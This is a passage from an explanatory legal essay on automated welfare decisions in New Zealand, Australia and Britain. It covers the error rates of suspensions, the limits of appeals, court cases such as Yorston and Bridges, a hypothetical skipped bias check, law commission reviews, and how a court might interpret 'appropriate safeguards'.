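To estimate how often it wrongly stops payments, an agency needs to check the cases of people who did not appeal. Suppose it suspends payments to 10,000 people, of whom 100 appeal and 70 win. If it reviews a random sample of 300 of the other 9,900 and finds that 30 should not have lost their money, it can estimate about 990 mistakes among those who did not appeal. Adding the 70 successful appeals brings the total to about 1,060, or 10.6% of all suspensions. This error rate is far lower than the 70% success rate among appeals and far higher than the 0.7% of suspensions that were overturned.

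### Whether a human appeal is enough

Defenders of automated first decisions can point out that officials also make mistakes, and that appeals exist for this reason. A claimant might well prefer an instant decision from a computer, with a review by a person within a week if she is unhappy, to a six-week wait for an official. This serves the claimant well when the program approves a new claim at slightly too low a rate, because she has some money and a letter showing how the agency calculated the amount, and she can ask for the rest.

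Notice and appeal offer much weaker protection when a payment stops. A fair appeal would then require at least that the person knows about the decision and can afford to wait, and that the reviewer is allowed to consider facts the program ignored. South Africa's appeals did not let reviewers consider such facts. New Zealand's reviewers can look at new facts, but the Act may prevent them from acting on the most important one, and the claimant has no automatic right to payment during the review.

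Better appeals could fix some of these problems. A legislature could continue payments during a challenge, set a short deadline for the review, and let reviewers accept a good reason for a late reply. It could also provide free help, because an appeal that only determined people can manage protects few of those who need it. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a case about Tennessee's automated Medicaid system, a federal judge wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get a benefit they are entitled to.

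But an appeal cannot adequately protect people whose payments are suspended because they did not answer a letter, since it helps only those who answer the next one. Some will have taken a job and no longer want the benefit. The rest are the claimants least likely to read a notice or meet a deadline. Most of them will never appeal, so the right to a human appeal cannot make a fully automated suspension fair to them. The agency has to send somebody to look for them before it stops their payments. If that fails, it has to restore the missed payments when they later come forward with a good reason for not replying.

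## Who decides whether safeguards are adequate, and what follows if they are not

Parliament, a regulator, a court or the agency itself may judge whether the agency's safeguards are adequate, and their powers differ a good deal. When a claimant has not replied, whether the agency looks for them before stopping their payments depends largely on who can require it to do so.

| Who judges | What they can examine | When | What they can order |
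|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | The bill, and whatever evidence it asks for | Mostly before the power exists | Any condition, or repeal; it can also make past errors lawful |
| The agency | The program, its data and every case | At any time | A pause, a correction or repayment |
| A regulator | Matters within its own statute | Usually after a complaint or a report of trouble | From a recommendation to a fine, depending on the regulator |
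| A court | Whether the agency acted lawfully | After somebody sues | It can set a decision aside, declare it unlawful or send it back |

Parliament has the greatest power but often little evidence, because it tends to legislate before the software exists. New Zealand's MPs could have asked for results in 2026, since much of the software was already running. Instead they had the Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026), in which officials answered no when asked whether any published inquiry, review or evaluation had informed the policy or was relevant to it, although the Robodebt Royal Commission had reported three years earlier. The statement did not show how often the software suspended people who were still eligible.

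The agency can review every case and shut the program down the same day. But it is judging its own work, and the officials who skipped a check may be the only people who know it was skipped.

Regulators are independent but may hear of a problem late. On 27 November 2024, Australia's employment department briefed the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office about the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments, 14 months after outside lawyers noticed them. The Ombudsman could then investigate and make recommendations, but could not order the department to repay anyone.

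### Yorston and the computer's mistakes

A court can order more, but only if it agrees to hear the case. In November 2023 Allan Yorston asked New Zealand's Ministry of Justice for a report of his criminal convictions. The software that produced the report replaced each conviction date with the date of sentence. Yorston believed that officials had falsified his record, and he applied for judicial review. The High Court held that it had no power to decide the claim, because filling in a report by computer was "wholly administrative" and "essentially mechanical", so there was no decision to review.

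The Court of Appeal of New Zealand disagreed in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026). The Ministry of Justice ran the system and was ultimately responsible for its accuracy, so producing the reports was an exercise of government power and "must be amenable to review". The judges left the real question, how far a court should go in reviewing something so mechanical, for another case.

Yorston still lost his appeal. It was moot because the ministry had corrected his reports after he sued, leaving the court nothing to put right. The judges also found that the errors were administrative, not deliberate. On 3 July, the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused him permission to appeal because no live issue remained, in a short judgment also called *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026).

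*Automation under review*, by the law firm Simpson Grierson, says the ruling puts agencies on notice that courts can review automated decisions. That is fair, but no court examined the software or ordered the ministry to repair it. The appeal judges were concerned that two kinds of report from one system contained several errors, but they could not pursue this because the parties had not argued it. Because the case was moot, a later court might also treat the remarks about review as unnecessary to the result.

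The Social Security Act already preserves judicial review of automated benefit decisions, so *Yorston* may matter more for the steps before a decision, such as a program recording that a claimant has not replied. The majority in *Pintarich* looked for an official who had reached a conclusion, whereas the New Zealand judges asked who was responsible for the system. The New Zealand approach suits automated systems much better, because somebody is always responsible for one.

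The judges also described a remedy outside the courts. A person can ask an agency to correct its information about them and, if it refuses, complain to the Privacy Commissioner. The Commissioner tries to settle the complaint and can refer it to an official who may take it to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. This could help a claimant whose letters went to an old address, but probably not one who complained that the ministry had never tested its program.

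### A skipped bias check

Suppose Ana, the carer in the earlier example, stays in hospital for 12 weeks, and the ministry's software cancels the orphan's benefit because she has not replied. Her lawyer then discovers that the ministry never assessed the software for bias, although the ADM Standard requires such an assessment before a system starts.

The cancellation could be void, meaning it never legally happened and the ministry still owes Ana the payments. It could be open to challenge, so it stands unless a court sets it aside. Or it could be valid even though the ministry was at fault, and the missing check would give her no claim to the money.

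Ana would probably have to go to the High Court to challenge the ministry's approval of the software. Benefits review committees and the appeal authority deal with decisions made "in relation to" a person. The approval affects thousands of people but is not about any particular person, and under sections 391 and 397 of the Act, an economic effect on someone is not enough to make a decision "in relation to" them.

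Ana's best argument starts from section 363A, which lets the ministry approve a system "only if" it is satisfied that the system's use is consistent with the Standard. If the ministry knew that nobody had assessed the software for bias, it could hardly have been satisfied, so the approval was unlawful. The deeming provision covers only decisions made using a system "under this section". Without a lawful approval, the cancellation was arguably not the decision of any official, and a computer has no power of its own to cancel a benefit. The New Zealand Parliament also expressly excused late publication but not a breach of the Standard, which helps Ana's case.

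The ministry can reasonably reply that it "must cancel" the benefit after eight weeks without an answer, whether a person or a program handles the file. If a judge set the cancellation aside, an official could cancel the benefit again the next day with effect from the same date, and courts can refuse a remedy that would achieve nothing. A judge might also hesitate to cast doubt on every other decision the software had made, including those that kept people's payments going.

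The cancellation is therefore probably open to challenge rather than void. Ana might get a declaration that the approval was unlawful, which would put pressure on the ministry to do the assessment but would not give her any money. She would have a much stronger case if the assessment would have revealed a problem that affected her, such as the ministry's notices often failing to reach people in her position.

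The four conditions apply when the ministry approves a system, so the approval may still be lawful if the ministry assessed the software before the launch but neglected the monitoring that the Standard requires afterwards. If the chief executive had approved an exception, there may be no breach.

### How the wording changes the answer

In such cases, courts in several countries ask what the legislature intended. In *Project Blue Sky* (1998), Australia's broadcasting regulator had set a quota for Australian television programmes that breached a trade agreement with New Zealand, which its statute required it to respect. The High Court of Australia held that the regulator had acted unlawfully but that the quota was still valid, because Parliament had not intended every such breach to invalidate what the regulator did. Skipping the same bias check could therefore invalidate a decision under one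 law but not under another.

| Legal position | Probable effect on the cancellation |
|---|---|
| The agency has signed a voluntary charter that promises a check | Valid |
| The check is in the agency's internal policy | Valid in most cases, though a court may ask why the agency ignored its own published policy |
| A statute requires the agency to have a standard, but does not make compliance a condition | Probably valid, with the agency at fault |
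| A statute allows a system "only if" the agency is satisfied that it meets the standard | Open to challenge |
| The standard is itself legislation | Open to challenge, and the agency cannot waive the check unless the legislation allows it |
| A statute provides that a decision has no effect without the check | Void |
| A statute provides that a missing check does not affect a decision | Valid, with the agency at fault |

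New Zealand has examples of several of these. The Algorithm Charter, a set of promises by government agencies, is voluntary and does not define the algorithms it covers, as the law firm Buddle Findlay's *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms* explains. The Ministry of Social Development's leadership team first approved the ADM Standard in 2022, as an internal document only. In July 2023, compliance with it became a condition for automating some child support decisions. If the ministry skipped a check now, a claimant would have a legal argument, whereas in 2022 she could only have complained. The Standard is still not legislation. Parliament labelled the regulations under the same Act "secondary legislation" but did not give the Standard that label.

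Australian claimants have no such condition in section 6A of their social security law, so they would have to rely on the general law.

The general law sometimes also requires a check for bias. British public bodies have a statutory duty to consider equality when they exercise their powers. In *Bridges* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using facial recognition without finding out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased.

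In *Director-General of Health v New Health New Zealand Incorporated* (2026), a campaign group argued that the head of New Zealand's health ministry should have considered the Bill of Rights before ordering councils to add fluoride to drinking water. Five Court of Appeal judges rejected a standalone duty to do so, according to NZ Lawyer's *NZ Court of Appeal rejects standalone Bill of Rights duty*. A New Zealander challenging an automated benefit decision would therefore probably have to show that the software had discriminated, not just that nobody had checked whether it did.

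### The two law commissions

Law reform bodies in both countries are considering whether the courts need clearer rules. The Law Commission for England and Wales called creating a legal framework for automated decisions "the most significant current challenge in public law", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission to review public sector use of AI in automated decisions*. It also considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising these decisions, Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reported.

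A claimant in England normally has three months at most to apply for judicial review, and must identify a legal error in a process she cannot see. The legal charity Public Law Project had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making by 2025, and it warns in *Public law litigation in the automated state* that a lack of judicial scrutiny could let unlawful practices develop. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, discussed in a lecture how well judicial review currently suits automated decisions. In an earlier paper, he called judicial review "by no means the only, or even primary, method" of regulating AI, though certainly an important one.

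The English commission suggested the topic in a 2021 consultation, paused its plans in 2023, and confirmed the project in its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025). The commission will examine whether automated decisions by public bodies need new legislation. It does not appear to have published a consultation paper or a date for its report yet.

The New Zealand project has a firmer timetable. In *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), the New Zealand Law Commission announced on 21 April that the Minister of Justice had asked for a review. Its president, Mark Hickford, said that agencies were dealing with legal risks in a "siloed" way, which could lead to both poor practice and unnecessary caution.

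The New Zealand Law Commission has since published the terms of reference for its review. The commission will consider when automation needs Parliament's authority, how existing law applies, whether to add safeguards, and matters of particular concern to Māori. The review covers simple rule-based systems and systems that only advise an official. It excludes the regulation of AI in general, and the commission will not advise on whether particular uses are legal. The commission intends to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028. The government will then decide whether to act.

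Parliament gave the Ministry of Social Development its general power about five weeks after the review was announced. By the time the commission reports, the ministry will have had that power for about two years.

### The case for enforcing existing law

There is a reasonable argument that no new legislation is needed because existing law is adequate if people enforce it. New Zealand's Official Information Act 1982 entitles people to ask for written reasons for a decision about them, including the facts behind it, and for the internal rules that officials applied. The Act makes no exception for decisions made by computers. Agencies must also stay within their legal powers and obey privacy and discrimination laws, whatever tools they use.

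Laws like these do not go out of date when the technology changes. They also cover decisions by officials, so an agency cannot avoid them by having an official sign off on an automated decision. New Zealand has long experience of applying them because algorithms have automated parts of its public administration since at least the early 2000s, according to a thesis on government AI by Bocacao (2026).

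British law offers further grounds for a challenge. Public Law Project (2021) listed several in its response to the Law Commission's consultation, including privacy, equality, data protection and "systemic fairness". Systemic fairness allows a court to examine a whole system instead of one person's case. In 2017 the Court of Appeal used it to rule that cuts to legal aid had made several kinds of decisions about prisoners inherently unfair. The Supreme Court narrowed this ground in July 2021.

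The argument is convincing about what agencies may lawfully do. Robodebt and the cancellations of Australian job seekers' payments both broke laws already in force. But both systems ran unlawfully for years before anybody stopped them. Somebody has to ask for the reasons, spot the error and sue, and Yorston got a corrected report only after he went to court. Existing law also seldom requires an agency to test a program before using it or to look for other people affected by the same error.

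Defenders of existing law can reply that new legislation also needs enforcing. The Digital Protections Framework that Australia's Parliament ordered, for example, is still a draft. New duties are therefore most useful if someone outside the agency can check that it has carried them out.

### What a court could do with "appropriate"

Suppose the operative part of a statute said, "The agency may use a computer to make any decision, with appropriate safeguards." A judge would first have to decide whose opinion counts. If the words were "safeguards that the agency considers appropriate", the court would probably intervene only if the agency's opinion was unreasonable. New Zealand's Parliament used similar wording in section 363A, which requires the ministry to consult anyone it "considers appropriate". The phrase "with appropriate safeguards" does not mention the agency's opinion, so a judge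 could decide independently whether the safeguards were appropriate, giving some weight to the agency's expertise.

Courts have made similar judgements under wording that was no more precise. SyRI was a Dutch system that linked government data to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud, among other things. In 2020 a court in The Hague reviewed the legislation behind it under the right to respect for private life. The court held that the safeguards were insufficient, partly because outsiders could not check how the risk model worked, and that the legislation had no binding effect.

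A judge could likewise use "appropriate" to set a minimum, by considering what claimants stand to lose, how often the system is wrong and what the agency has promised in its own standard. The judge could reasonably hold that a system for suspending benefits lacks appropriate safeguards if nobody has tested it on real cases, or if an eligible person who was too ill to reply cannot recover the missed payments.

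A court is poorly placed to decide whether a deadline should be 20 or 30 working days, or whether testers need 300 cases or 3,000. Regulations are a better way to settle such details, and British ministers already have the power to make them for the safeguards in Article 22C. A court also hears only about the safeguards that matter to the case before it, so a ruling that one was missing would not establish that the others were enough.

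Clear instructions elsewhere in the statute would also override the word "appropriate". If the agency "must suspend" a benefit when no reply arrives, a New Zealand judge could not use "appropriate" to change "must" to "may". But the phrase "appropriate safeguards" would still limit the agency's power to use a computer. The judge could hold that officials must handle the suspensions themselves until the agency has a reliable way of finding people like Ana.
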